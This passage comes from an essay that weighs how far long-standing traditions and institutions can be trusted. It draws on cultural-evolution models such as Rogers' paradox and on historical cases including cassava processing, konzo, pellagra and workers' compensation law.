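The calculation assumes that episodes are independent, but they tend to come in clusters. Fifty towns whose grain rots in the same wet summer have learned about only one summer. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases in each cluster and *r* is the correlation between cases in the same cluster, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If 2,300 episodes fall into 23 clusters of a hundred, they are equivalent to about 211 independent episodes when the correlation is only 0.1, and to 23 when it is 1.

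The same thing happens when groups adopt many rules together. To test their idea that modern organisations work best when they imitate the close ties of a tribe, Richerson and Boyd compared the armies of the Second World War. By their account, after allowing for numbers, supplies and air power, 100 German soldiers could do what took about 120 British or American soldiers or 200 Soviet ones. They credit practices such as recruiting each division from one region and keeping men who had trained together in the same unit. The war included thousands of engagements, but in nearly all of them German recruitment was combined with German training, officers and postal service. To study the effect of recruitment alone, researchers therefore have only a handful of armies to compare. The explanation may well be right, but the number of battles adds little evidence for it.

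An institution's defenders should therefore ask how many times it has been tested against the danger under separate conditions. A banking rule that a thousand banks followed through one long boom has been tested closer to once than a thousand times. Old trials are also weaker evidence once conditions change, and people can't learn from a trial that nobody survives.

### Do people understand what they are choosing?

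The arithmetic assumes that people try variants at random. If they have some idea why one rule works better than another, they can skip most of the trials. For example, if a bow has ten features and each can take two forms, there are 1,024 possible bows. An archer who tries them blindly may need to test hundreds, but one who knows that eight of the features make no difference has to test only four.

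In their 2002 paper, Richerson and his co-authors list non-random variation among the forces of cultural evolution and argue that it makes evolution faster than random mutation and selection could. They have never claimed that cultural variation is as blind as genetic mutation. The 2024 paper separates forces that "just happen", such as errors of memory and the deaths of people with worse equipment, from those that involve a decision. Polynesian voyagers with better boats were more likely to reach a new island alive, which would have improved boats even if no builder ever compared two designs. Builders presumably did compare designs, so the question is how much of the improvement came from those comparisons.

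Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. They gave volunteers a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. The volunteers worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, and the next person saw some of the results before starting. The wheels became faster along the chain, but people's understanding of what made them fast did not improve. In a second version, volunteers could also pass on their theories, but this did not speed up progress. Most of the theories covered only one factor, and people who inherited one explored fewer designs.

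This supports Henrich's claim that useful things can evolve without anyone understanding them. It also shows that this can happen in few trials, since a whole chain made only 25 attempts. But the conditions made improvement easy, because every attempt used the same track and produced an exact speed within seconds, and a bad design did no harm. Few institutions provide feedback like that, and a rule for preventing rare disasters provides almost none.

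Field evidence is more mixed. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood (2021), in *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology*, asked Hadza hunters in Tanzania about the bows they make and use. The hunters understood much, but not all, of how a bow's design affects its performance, so their bows probably reflect both reasoning and the copying of features whose purpose nobody understands.

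The anthropologist Manvir Singh gives human judgment a larger role. In *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture* (2022), he argues that people keep and pass on whatever they think serves their goals, so cultural practices come to seem more and more effective over time. What seems effective usually is effective when people can see the results, as with a spear, but when they can't, the same process produces rituals and magic that are well designed to look as if they work.

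Singh's account is the most useful of these for judging institutions, because it explains why a rule can go through many episodes without improving much. A healer whose patients mostly recover anyway has hundreds of apparent successes. Similarly, a government may credit its security procedures for every year without an attack. These episodes are trials, because they affect whether people keep the practice, but they select for practices that look effective. Anyone counting trials should therefore also judge how well the people involved could tell success from failure.

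Admitting that people reason weakens one traditionalist argument. If reasoning guided most of the changes to an institution, the institution could have become good with few trials, as probably happened with much of English law. But then it is largely a record of what intelligent people thought, and its defenders can no longer say that it holds knowledge beyond the reach of reason. Steele made this objection to Hayek's appeal to imitation, because imitation requires people to judge that another group is doing better and to work out why. To argue that an institution holds tested knowledge that reason can't reach, its defenders have to show the trials, and if they rely on reasoning instead, they have to show that the reasoning was good, as does anyone who proposes a new plan.

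### Is selection still at work?

Even a rule that was tested many times in the past may now be changing under conditions that no longer test it. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) that this has happened to the deepest norms and values of modern societies. A few centuries ago the world had many poor, fairly separate peasant cultures. They changed slowly, and famine, war and disease did more harm to those with badly adapted customs. Since then, cultures have merged into a few very large ones, wealth and peace allow badly adapted ones to survive, and people revise their values much faster. Hanson expects less variety, weaker selection and faster change to make values drift away from whatever keeps a society going. He treats falling birth rates as the clearest symptom. He makes an exception for business firms, which are still numerous and still fail often.

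One reply to Hanson is that the old kind of selection was terrible, and we should be glad that a third of men no longer die in clan wars, even though we lost a source of information. Hanson can accept this and still be right that the information is gone.

Merging may also help, because ideas spread faster and more people contribute to them when a population is large and well connected. Richerson and colleagues treat such networks as a requirement for culture to accumulate at all. This argument is good where people can easily see what works, as with vaccines or solar panels, but weaker for values, whose effects on a whole society may take generations to appear.

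Another reply is that people guide the change by arguing about their values and choosing policies on purpose. Richerson and colleagues think such deliberate choice is the way to avoid the harsher forms of selection. But people judge policies by goals that they also got from their culture, so if those goals drift, their deliberate choices may drift too. Birth rates show how hard it is to tell whether a society has gone wrong. Hanson regards their fall as a sign of failure, while Richerson and colleagues consider it good news because it has largely removed an earlier generation's fear of overpopulation.

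Hanson also expects small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to grow at the expense of the mainstream if the trend continues. In that case selection still operates, though it has become slow, and it would replace modern culture without repairing it. His argument seems strongest as a warning that a value's spread across the rich world in fifty years is very weak evidence that it works, because there have been few separate societies to compare and hardly any time to see the results.

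The shortage of trials is most severe for rules that have to cover the whole world. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, argue that societies usually learned to manage a resource only after they had grown to its scale, and that competition among groups drove much of this learning. Nations with better water laws can outcompete nations with bad ones. But selection could produce good rules for a planet's atmosphere only if there were many societies that each controlled their own planet, and we have only one planet. In the 1980s, Steele made the same point about the world economy. He wrote that natural selection does not adapt life on Earth as a whole to anything, and that it cannot adapt a world social order either.

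Below the global level, selection is very uneven. Waring and colleagues estimate that there are about 200 nations, which typically last some 250 years, and around 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. At those rates, fewer than one nation but at least 15 million companies are replaced each year, so company practices are tested far more than national constitutions. But the market tests whether a company can obtain resources and customers, whatever harm it does to outsiders. Among large corporations, higher revenue goes with higher carbon emissions. A practice can pass millions of these trials and still be dangerous to everyone, because none of them tested for that danger.

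Waring and colleagues leave open the possibility of global rules. Their models leave out foresight, and they acknowledge that people may solve shared problems more readily than the models predict. They note that some global agreements already exist, including the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Because there is only one ozone layer, the governments that signed it could not observe how a similar treaty had worked elsewhere. They had to rely on what chemists told them and on each other.

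## Compare the pace of change with the pace of learning

The grain calculation assumed that the two storage rules would keep failing at the same rates for 2,300 years. But the climate, the crops and the pests would change long before one town had finished its test, and much of the record would come from conditions that no longer existed. So it matters how fast conditions change compared with how fast people can learn and adjust.

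In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers built a simple model of this comparison. He imagined an animal called the snerdwump and asked when snerdwumps that copy their elders would do better than those that find things out for themselves. Much of the later theory starts from his answer, which can be derived with school algebra.

### When copying pays

Each generation has to choose a behaviour, such as which plants to eat. The right choice is worth *b* and the wrong one is worth nothing. Individual learners test the plants themselves and always find the right one, but the effort and stomach aches amount to a loss of *c*, so each ends up with *b* − *c*. Copiers avoid this loss by doing whatever a randomly chosen member of the previous generation did. Between generations, the environment changes with probability *u*, which makes all the old behaviour wrong.

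Let *q* be the share of copiers in the population and *R* the chance that a copier behaves correctly. A copier can be right only if the environment has not just changed, which has probability 1 − *u*. In that case she is right if she copied a learner, or if she copied another copier who was right:

*R* = (1 − *u*)[(1 − *q*) + *qR*]

Solving for *R* gives

*R* = (1 − *u*)(1 − *q*) ÷ [1 − *q*(1 − *u*)]

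A copier earns *bR* on average. This falls as copiers become more common and increasingly copy one another. Animals that earn more leave more offspring, who inherit their way of learning, so copiers spread while *bR* is above *b* − *c* and decline when it is below. Their share settles where the two are equal, which happens when *R* = 1 − *k*, where *k* = *c*/*b* is the cost of learning as a fraction of the benefit. Putting this into the equation for *R* gives the equilibrium share of copiers:

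*q* = (*k* − *u*) ÷ [*k*(1 − *u*)]

If *u* is greater than *k*, there are no copiers at all. With *k* = 0.4, the results are:

| Chance of change per generation | Share who copy | Share of everyone behaving correctly | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 61% | 0.6*b* |
| 10% | 83% | 67% | 0.6*b* |
| 20% | 63% | 75% | 0.6*b* |
| 30% | 36% | 86% | 0.6*b* |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0.6*b* |

The first copier in a population of learners must copy a learner, so she goes wrong only if the environment has just changed. On average, she loses *ub* by relying on old information and gains *c* by not learning for herself. Copying can therefore get started only if *u* is less than *c*/*b*, which is why the cutoff is at *u* = *k*.

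Whether change is too fast for tradition therefore also depends on how much of the benefit learning uses up. Suppose that learning uses up 90 per cent of it and the environment changes every other generation on average. The formula then gives 89 per cent copiers, although they are right only a tenth of the time. People may stick to a tradition because finding out for themselves would use up most of the benefit, and their loyalty is then poor evidence that the tradition works.

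In Rogers's own version, the environment has two states, a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, and each shock picks one of the two states at random, so half the shocks change nothing. Outdated behaviour therefore gains nothing on average, instead of always being wrong, but the formula is the same when copying carries no penalty. Aoki and Feldman (2014) reviewed such models in *Evolution of learning strategies in temporally and spatially variable environments* and reached the same formula for an environment in which every change leads to a state nobody has met before. In *Model 18*, an online tutorial that simulates 10,000 agents with values equivalent to the table's 10 per cent row, copiers fluctuate around 80 per cent of the population.

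### Why copying leaves the population no better off

The average payoff in the table never changes, because learners get *b* − *c* whatever others do, and copiers spread until they get no more than that. Biologists call this Rogers' paradox, and Boyd and colleagues set out to solve it. When the environment changes in 10 per cent of generations, copiers avoid losing *c* to learning, but two in five of them do the wrong thing, which lowers the copiers' average payoff by the same amount.

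Copying can even leave a population worse off. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2010), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, simulated a population spread over a grid, where individuals could copy their neighbours. Under some conditions, copying spread even though it pushed average fitness below that of a population whose members all learned for themselves.

Rogers also calculated that for 90 per cent of a population to copy others while 95 per cent behave correctly, the environment can change only about once in 162 generations, or nearly 4,700 years for humans by his estimate. Hardly any institution has had an environment that stable.

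But the figure applies to people who copy at random and never check the result. Rogers acknowledged that his snerdwumps do none of the things that Boyd and colleagues think make human copying useful, such as imitating successful people and improving on what they copy.

He also warned that the model is probably a poor guide to social behaviour, where the value of an action depends on how many others do it. This limits how far it applies to the rules that interested Hayek. Nobody gains much by following a better rule alone, as with the drinking norm in Boyd and Richerson's model, so learning is likely to be slower for such rules than for food taboos or boat-building.

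### Checking what you copy

The most natural repair is to let people copy first and then learn for themselves if the copied behaviour turns out to be wrong. Theorists call this critical social learning, and Aoki and Feldman include it among the eleven models they review. Suppose everyone does it, copying doesn't reduce the payoff, and individual learning always succeeds. People then have to learn for themselves only when the environment has just changed, so their average payoff is *b* − *uc*. With *k* = 0.4 and a 10 per cent chance of change, this is 0.96*b*, compared with 0.6*b* in Rogers's model. Even at a 40 per cent chance of change, where plain copying dies out, it is 0.84*b*.

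So tradition can be very valuable in a changing world if people can tell when it has stopped working. Aoki and Feldman state this ability as an assumption of the model. The assumption is reasonable for a bow, because an archer can see where the arrows land.

A small extension of the model shows how much depends on it. Suppose that people notice a wrong practice with probability *d*, and otherwise keep it. If everyone learns this way, the share who behave correctly settles at

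*Q* = *d* ÷ [1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *d*)]

With a 10 per cent chance of change and *k* = 0.4, people who notice half of their outdated practices still average 0.87*b*. If they notice only one in ten, they average about 0.51*b*, less than the 0.6*b* they would each get by ignoring tradition altogether. Individual learners would then spread until the average was back at 0.6*b*, and Rogers' paradox would return. Outdated rules against rare disasters are hard to notice, because in an ordinary year they look the same as sound ones.

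### Old conditions, new conditions

The kind of change matters as well as its speed. In one model that Aoki and Feldman review, the environment alternates between two states, such as hot and cold. A population of only copiers can then survive and do better than a population of learners, because it keeps both behaviours in circulation and each becomes right again when its conditions return. For example, if individual learning kills 40 per cent of those who try it and the wrong behaviour kills 50 per cent, the copiers' long-run average survival is 71 per cent, against 60 per cent for learners.

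This doesn't work if every change brings conditions nobody has met before. No old behaviour fits them, so immediately after the change only individual learners can find the right behaviour. In that model, copiers alone cannot hold out against individual learners, however rare the changes are.

In a third case, knowledge goes out of date at different times for different people. Some people always have the right behaviour, and because they survive more often, others are more likely to copy them. If the chance that a person's knowledge goes out of date in a generation is lower than the fitness lost by learning, copiers replace learners completely and the population is better off. Tradition therefore works much better when change is gradual, or when old conditions return, than when something new suddenly affects everyone at once.

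People seem to recognise part of this distinction. Deffner, Kleinow and McElreath (2020), in *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments*, ran a laboratory experiment with 237 mostly German participants, who sometimes moved to a place where a different choice was best and sometimes stayed while the best choice changed over time. Participants relied more on copying after a move. This makes sense because residents already know what works there. When Amundsen came to King William Island, for example, the Netsilik could teach him how to live there. When conditions are new to everybody, nobody nearby has that knowledge yet.

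### A contest between ways of learning

Mathematical models can compare only a few simple strategies at a time. Rendell and colleagues (2010) compared 104 strategies in *Why Copy Others?* by holding a computer tournament with a €10,000 prize.

Each entry was a set of instructions for simulated agents, which could perform up to 100 behaviours with different payoffs. In each round, an agent could innovate, observe or exploit. Innovating revealed the exact payoff of a new behaviour picked at random. Observing gave a less reliable report of what another agent was doing. Exploiting meant performing a behaviour the agent already knew, and was the only way to earn anything. Each payoff had a certain chance of changing in every round. Agents lived for 50 rounds on average, and those with higher average earnings were more likely to reproduce.

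The winner, a strategy called *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely by observing, and so did the runner-up. When the organisers altered the winner so that it could only innovate, it came last among the finalists. In competition with the original, the altered version could not establish itself until each payoff had a 50 per cent chance of changing in every round, which made most knowledge out of date within a round or two.

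The organisers had not expected copying to do so well, since innovating took no more time than observing. Copying won because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew. Observing a random agent therefore usually meant learning a behaviour which that agent had already chosen over a few others, whereas an agent that innovated learned a behaviour picked at random.

This is good evidence that copying can pay when things change quickly, but it is weaker evidence for following tradition. The agents copied what others were doing in the current round, not what earlier generations had done. The winner also trusted its information less as it aged. It estimated the value of a behaviour as

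*w*(1 − *p*)<sup>*i*</sup> + *m*[1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*i*</sup>]

where *w* is the payoff it remembered, *i* is the number of rounds since it learned it, *p* is its estimate of the chance of change per round, and *m* is the average payoff of all behaviours. If that chance is 1 per cent, a memory ten rounds old keeps 90 per cent of its weight. At 10 per cent, it keeps only 35 per cent. The best strategy in the tournament was to copy current practice and steadily discount anything old.

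Three features of the contest also made copying safer than it often is. Payoffs changed one at a time, so some good behaviours were always in use. No payoff was negative, so a bad choice wasted a round but did no further harm. And copiers usually shared the population with innovators. Strategies that did well against others tended to earn less when they made up the whole population, where pure copiers depended on copying errors for new behaviours.

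Free-riding of this sort may happen among people too. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (2026), a review, describes economic models in which people who can watch each other's experiments run too few of their own. Several experiments have found that people explore less in groups, though the overall evidence is mixed.

### How much change culture needs

In the theory of cultural evolution, the capacity for culture evolves because environments change, which is nearly the opposite of the stability that critics say the theory assumes. In a world that never changed, natural selection could build the right behaviour into the genes, and nobody would need to learn anything. Rogers pointed out that if change were slow enough, selection would still favour inborn behaviour over any kind of learning. In the table, copying keeps increasing as change becomes rarer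 only because snerdwumps have no inborn behaviour to fall back on. Culture has the advantage when the environment changes too fast for genes to keep up but slowly enough for traditions to do so. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* (2023) summarises the theory in much the same way.

*A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning* (2025) supports this. In its simulation, individuals with very small artificial brains had to judge the quality of food from cues such as colour or smell, while the meaning of the cues changed at different rates. The results broadly matched the researchers' prediction that no learning would evolve in an unchanging environment, individual learning would evolve in a highly variable one, and copying, alone or combined with individual learning, would evolve in between.

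This finding explains why people can learn from each other at all, but it doesn't make any particular tradition more trustworthy when change speeds up. Once people have the capacity for culture, a custom is more likely to be right the longer its conditions have lasted, and most likely if they never change. Deferring to elders is therefore a good policy only where the elders grew up in similar conditions. In another simulation, *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025), learners in more variable environments gave less weight to what others were doing, to their age and to their past success, and more weight to the payoffs they were getting. Many learners in highly variable environments even came to prefer the minority's choice.

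In 2001, Richerson, Boyd and the archaeologist Robert Bettinger applied this reasoning to the origins of farming. They argued that the variable Pleistocene climates, which may have favoured the capacity for culture, made farming impossible. The last ice age was dry, its air was low in the carbon dioxide that plants need to grow, and its climate swung sharply over short periods. Farming depends on extensive knowledge of particular plants, soils and seasons, and on crops that people have altered over many generations, so each swing could have undone the work before people benefited from it. The present epoch, the Holocene, began about 11,700 years ago, when the climate became warmer, wetter and far more stable. People in several separate regions then turned to farming, and competition eventually spread it almost everywhere that crops would grow.

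The timing fits, since humans with modern abilities had lived through tens of thousands of years of ice age without becoming farmers. It is harder to say how much of the change was due to stability, because warmth, rain and carbon dioxide increased at the same time. Farming also began thousands of years later in some regions than in others, so a stable climate can't have been enough to start it. The economist Andrea Matranga has proposed almost the opposite cause, that greater differences between the seasons pushed people in certain places into farming. The two ideas are compatible, since people can learn to prepare for even a harsh winter because winter comes every year, whereas a climate that shifts every few centuries makes what they have learned less useful.

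### Do changeable climates weaken tradition?

Rogers's model also predicts that people today will care less about tradition if their ancestors' environment changed a great deal from one generation to the next. Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, tested this with temperatures that climate scientists had reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores, corals and other records. They divided the years from 500 to 1900 into seventy generations of 20 years, averaged the temperature in each, and measured how much these averages varied. To link the results to modern countries, they matched the languages people speak to the places where each ethnic group traditionally lived.

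To measure attitudes, they used the World Values Survey, which describes a person who thinks it important to follow family and religious customs and asks respondents to rate from 1 to 6 how similar they are to that person. Across 75 countries, greater instability in the past went with less attachment to tradition. A country one standard deviation above the average in instability scored about 0.2 points lower (0.36 to 0.39 of a standard deviation, depending on whether the comparison controlled for income, distance from the equator and some features of the ancestral societies). Instability alone accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation between countries.

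Giuliano and Nunn also studied behaviour, and found that polygamy, cousin marriage and norms about women's work persisted less in countries with less stable ancestral climates. Among people living in the same American city, the children of immigrants from such countries were less likely to marry within their ancestral group or speak its language at home. Indigenous people in the United States and Canada were less likely to speak their traditional language if their ancestors' lands had a less stable climate. This result held after accounting for variation between years, which North American drought records are detailed enough to separate from changes between generations. The distinction matters because the theory is about whether parents' knowledge still suits their children, and people can learn within one lifetime that some years are bad.

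These results have several weaknesses. Temperatures typically varied by only about a quarter of a degree Celsius between generations, and the study did not measure whether these differences changed the best way to live. Countries farther from the equator had more variable climates, but they also differ from tropical countries in many other ways. Governments and schools in North America suppressed Indigenous languages, so whether people still speak one is a rough measure of how much they value tradition.

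A more basic dispute concerns the individual-level results. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024), in a replication also called *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, compared the published descriptions of the analyses with the computer code and found mismatches in all six equations they examined. For example, Giuliano and Nunn's article said that survey respondents were assigned to ethnic groups by mother tongue, but the survey had asked which language they spoke at home. An immigrant's child who had given up the family's language could therefore be matched to the wrong ancestors. When Bertoli and colleagues corrected what they could, the link with climate was almost always smaller and no longer statistically significant. Their published version (2026) is milder, calling the relationship "more nuanced". Giuliano and Nunn issued a correction to their article and a reply, *A Note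 on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"* (2024).

The replication did not re-test the comparison between countries, so it doesn't count against that result, but that result is also the one most open to other explanations. For now the prediction has some support but has not been firmly confirmed. Even firm confirmation would be about how much people value tradition, not whether their traditions still work.

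### Measuring the two speeds

To compare the speeds for a real institution, we need the chance of change during one of its own learning cycles, which may be much shorter or longer than a human generation. A cycle runs from the time people act on a rule to the time they have seen the results and can revise it. If conditions have a probability *a* of changing in an important way each year, and the cycle takes *T* years, then

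*u* = 1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*T*</sup>

Suppose that this probability is 3 per cent a year. An institution that reviews its rules every five years faces a 14 per cent chance of change in each cycle, and one that takes 25 years faces a 53 per cent chance. If learning uses up 40 per cent of the benefit, relying on the previous cycle's practice can be worthwhile for the first institution but not for the second, although both face the same environment. The second would have to learn faster. Even five years may be too slow for a technology such as AI, whose abilities change within months.

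Shorter cycles contain fewer trials. If conditions have a 3 per cent chance of changing each year, they last about 33 years on average. If the danger comes once a decade, a group with only its own history to go on, such as a single country, meets it about three times before its old results become unreliable. Telling a rule that fails 10 per cent of the time from one that fails 20 per cent of the time took about 200 cases of each, or 400 in total, so about 120 separate groups would have to pool their experience before conditions changed.

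## Look for practices that no longer fit their environment

Mismatch is harm or failure that arises when a trait shaped by one environment operates in a different one. A rule that has passed many trials can still become mismatched, either because its surroundings change or because people carry it, or only part of it, to a new place. Food provides the clearest cases, because chemists can measure what a recipe does whether or not the cook understands it.

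### Why Tukanoans wait two days

Cassava, also called manioc, is a starchy root that at least 800 million people eat as a staple. All varieties contain cyanogens, chemicals that release cyanide when the plant's cells are damaged. Scraping and boiling make the "sweet" varieties safe to eat, but "bitter" varieties contain far more cyanogens. The Tukanoan people of north-west Amazonia prefer roots that are highly toxic even for bitter cassava, yet there is no evidence that cyanide makes them ill.

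In *Cultural Selection* (2024), the philosopher Tim Lewens draws on fieldwork by the anthropologist Darna Dufour to describe how Tukanoan women turn these roots into a bread called casabe. They peel, wash and grate the roots, then wash and squeeze the mash in a strainer to separate the fibre from the starch and liquid. Once the starch has settled, they boil the liquid straight away to make a drink, but the fibre and starch have to stand, ideally for 48 hours, before the women recombine and bake them.

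Bread baked without the wait contains 7.6 per cent of the cyanogens in the raw root. Waiting 24 hours lowers this only to 7.4 per cent, but waiting 48 hours lowers it to 3.2 per cent. The earlier steps therefore remove more than nine-tenths of the poison, and the second day of waiting removes more than half of what is left.

Henrich made this procedure famous. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he imagines a Tukanoan mother who wonders whether every step is necessary, since the work takes about a quarter of her day. She would find that a much shorter method removed the bitter taste, made nobody sick at first, and left her more time for her children. Years later her family would develop goitre or nerve damage, and no one would connect it with the bread. Henrich concludes that she does better to copy the whole procedure on trust, because it protects her family for reasons that nobody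 knows.

Lewens accepts that the technique built up over generations and that daughters learn it from their mothers. But he objects that Henrich explains how the wait survives, not how it started. If nobody could tell that waiting did any good, it is unclear why the first woman who tried it carried on, or why anyone copied her. Henrich suggests that people copy healthy neighbours. But her better health would have taken years to appear, and other illnesses could have hidden it. Neighbours who did notice would not have known whether to copy her baking, her singing or her hair. Dufour's measurements make this harder to explain, because a woman who began by waiting only one day would have gained almost no protection.

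Tukanoans may wait because the bread then tastes better. Dufour told Mercier and Morin, as they report in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* (2019), that the delay improves fermentation and gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that Tukanoans prefer. Lewens adds that women try each other's casabe at communal meals and that good bakers are highly respected. People could therefore copy the best bread and get less cyanide as a side effect. Some may also know more about the poison than Henrich supposes. One woman told Dufour that she fed grated mash to her chickens only after storing it, because fresh mash could kill them.

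This account better explains how the wait began, though much of it rests on what Dufour told these writers about one people. Mercier and Morin admit that Tukanoans may have come to like the taste because they were already waiting, and they suggest testing this by offering both kinds of bread to people from other cultures. On either account, the wait protects people who know nothing about chronic poisoning, so Henrich's central claim still holds, although Lewens weakens the idea that the copying was blind.

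If people relied on taste, though, they were protected only as long as sour bread was also safe. Suppose a trader sold a powder that soured the dough in an hour. The casabe would taste right, and people would have no reason to wait for the second day.

### Cassava without the full technique

According to Carter, Fresco and colleagues (1997), in *Introduction and diffusion of cassava in Africa*, Portuguese traders brought cassava to Africa from Brazil in the sixteenth century, and Africans carried it inland over the next two to three hundred years. The Portuguese did not bring the Amazonian processing methods. Nweke, Spencer and Lynam (2002), in *The Cassava Transformation*, report that people in the Congo at first only sliced and boiled the roots, which is not enough to make bitter varieties safe to eat. The technique for making gari, a dry food of grated and roasted cassava, did not reach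 the island of São Tomé until about 1780.

Henrich uses this history to test whether the technique is easy to work out. If it were, Africans would soon have developed it, but chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious problem after hundreds of years. Some African groups did develop effective methods, but these have spread slowly.

The most dramatic result is konzo, a disease that permanently stiffens and weakens the legs, usually in less than a week. It strikes people who have spent several weeks eating badly processed bitter cassava and little protein, which the body needs to break down cyanide. An Italian doctor named Trolli first described it in the Belgian Congo in the 1930s. In *Konzo*, Nzwalo and Cliff (2011) counted 6,788 cases in reports published up to 2009, including 3,459 in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 2,404 in Mozambique. The true number is certainly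 higher, and unofficial reports put it at 100,000 in the Congo alone in 2000. The World Health Organization estimates that there are 1,066 new cases and 227 deaths a year across six countries, as cited in *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* (Chen and Wu, 2024).

But many of the victims came from communities that knew how to process cassava. In 1981, during a severe drought, more than 1,000 people in northern Mozambique developed konzo. In one village the rate was 34 per 1,000, according to *Pattern and Epidemiology of Poisoning in the East African Region*. Hans Rosling, a Swedish doctor who investigated the outbreak, recalled in *Factfulness* that everyone there had always known cassava needed three days of processing (quoted in a reader's comment on Mercier and Morin's article). The harvest had failed, and farmers sold all their processed cassava because the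 government was paying record prices for it. They were then too hungry to wait three days, and ate roots straight from the field.

Nzwalo and Cliff likewise attribute poor cassava processing in konzo areas to short cuts that people take when food is scarce. They add that drought can raise cyanogen levels so much that the usual methods no longer remove enough. A woman who prepares cassava exactly as her mother did may then still poison her family.

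Konzo therefore supports Henrich less than it first seems to. The missing technique may explain why many Africans carry low levels of cyanide in their blood, but epidemics mostly come when drought, war or poverty disrupts a method that normally works well enough. The problem also doesn't reliably shrink as people gain experience. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* reports that in six Congolese villages with records going back to 1954, cases were sporadic for decades, then appeared every year for 14 years and peaked at 29 in 2013. The paper attributes this to plant diseases and people moving into other work, both of which reduced cassava production.

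Chen and Wu estimate that cyanide in cassava flour also lowers the typical Congolese child's IQ by about 2.4 points. They multiplied the median amount in the flour, 12.5 milligrams per kilogram, by the loss of 0.19 points per milligram that an earlier study of Congolese children had found. That study adjusted for differences between households, but it was not an experiment, so poverty could explain part of the loss. If the estimate is even roughly right, the harm is large across a country but, unlike konzo, too small for a parent to notice in one child.

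Researchers have developed a remedy called the "wetting method", in which cooks mix the flour with water and spread it in a thin layer to break down the remaining cyanogens. In villages where researchers introduced it, average cyanide fell from 19–41 milligrams per kilogram to 8–12, close to the World Health Organization's limit of 10.

This doesn't mean Africans should have refused cassava until they had learned the whole Amazonian technique. Nweke and colleagues point out that it was the only crop to survive the Mozambican drought. When it too ran short, new cases of paralysis stopped, but people began to die of starvation.

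### Maize without lime

Maize has a similar history, but the outcome is clearer. For millennia, people in Mexico and Central America have prepared it in water made alkaline with lime, wood ash or burnt seashells, a process called nixtamalization. The alkali loosens the hulls and makes the grain easier to grind. It also frees niacin, a B vitamin that the body can hardly absorb from untreated maize. People who eat little besides untreated maize can develop pellagra, which causes skin sores, diarrhoea, dementia and eventually death.

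Europeans adopted maize without the treatment. Their mills could grind it dry, so they had no obvious need to soak it, and they lost the hidden benefit of doing so. A Spanish doctor, Gaspar Casal, described pellagra in 1735, and the disease later became common among poor farm workers in northern Italy.

In the American South, settlers ate untreated maize for generations before doctors began to report large outbreaks of pellagra in the early 1900s. By then many poor families in cotton country lived on cornmeal, molasses and fat pork, and new mills were removing the most nutritious part of the grain. As with konzo, leaving out the treatment did most of its damage once the rest of the diet got worse. Slate Star Codex's review gives the American toll as three million cases and up to 100,000 deaths over four hundred years, but nearly all of them occurred in the first four decades of the twentieth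 century.

Many doctors thought pellagra was an infection. In 1914, the US Public Health Service put Joseph Goldberger in charge of the problem. He noticed that inmates of asylums and orphanages developed the disease but the staff did not. He added milk, meat and eggs to the inmates' meals, and the disease almost vanished. He then produced it in healthy prisoners by feeding them a poor Southern diet. But the epidemic continued because the families at risk could not afford better food.

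In 1937 the biochemist Conrad Elvehjem showed that niacin cured the canine equivalent of pellagra. From the early 1940s, millers and bakers added vitamins to flour and bread under wartime federal rules and state laws. Pellagra deaths had already been falling for about a decade as diets improved, and enrichment completed the decline. The Slate Star Codex review instead credits an industrial version of nixtamalization with ending the epidemic.

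The mismatch had lasted about two centuries in Europe and, in its epidemic form, about forty years in the United States. People could have ended it at any time by copying the old recipe, which millions of Mexicans still used. But nobody could recognise the recipe as a remedy until they knew diet was the cause, and by then scientists could supply the vitamin directly.

### Forty years of industrial accidents

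Laws can also outlive the conditions they suited. The sociologist William Ogburn, in *Social Change* (1922), used the term "cultural lag" for the delay before rules and customs adjust to a change in technology or circumstances. He thought that inventions usually come first and that law, family life and government follow. His test case was the treatment of American workers injured by machines.

Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue his employer and prove negligence. The employer could avoid liability by showing that the worker had also been careless, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the injured man had accepted the risk when he took the job. Ogburn argued that these rules were tolerable in a small workshop, where the tools were simple and a man could watch the few people he worked with. They made much less sense on a railway or in a steel mill, where accidents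 were frequent and often no particular person was to blame.

He dated the problem from about 1870, when industrial accidents had become numerous, and its solution from about 1910, when states began to pass workers' compensation laws, a lag of about forty years. These laws required employers to pay fixed sums for injuries at work, whoever was at fault. New York passed one in 1910, but its highest court struck it down the next year. Most other states had one by 1920, but Mississippi did not pass one until 1948.

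The old rules were judge-made law, in one of the areas where Hayek thought judges had been biased. They lasted partly because mill owners who won in court had no reason to change them, and the people who lost money under them, such as widows whose claims failed, had little power to do so. Legislation replaced the outdated rules after investigators had counted the deaths and courts had begun to make employers' costs less predictable.

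Other sociologists objected that Ogburn could measure a lag only by assuming that he knew the correct adjustment. Saying that the law was forty years late assumes that factories required compensation laws. But many trade unionists at first preferred to abolish the employers' defences and let workers sue for full damages. Someone who agrees with them could argue that compensation laws did not end the lag, and someone who thinks workers should bear the risks they accept could deny that there was any lag.

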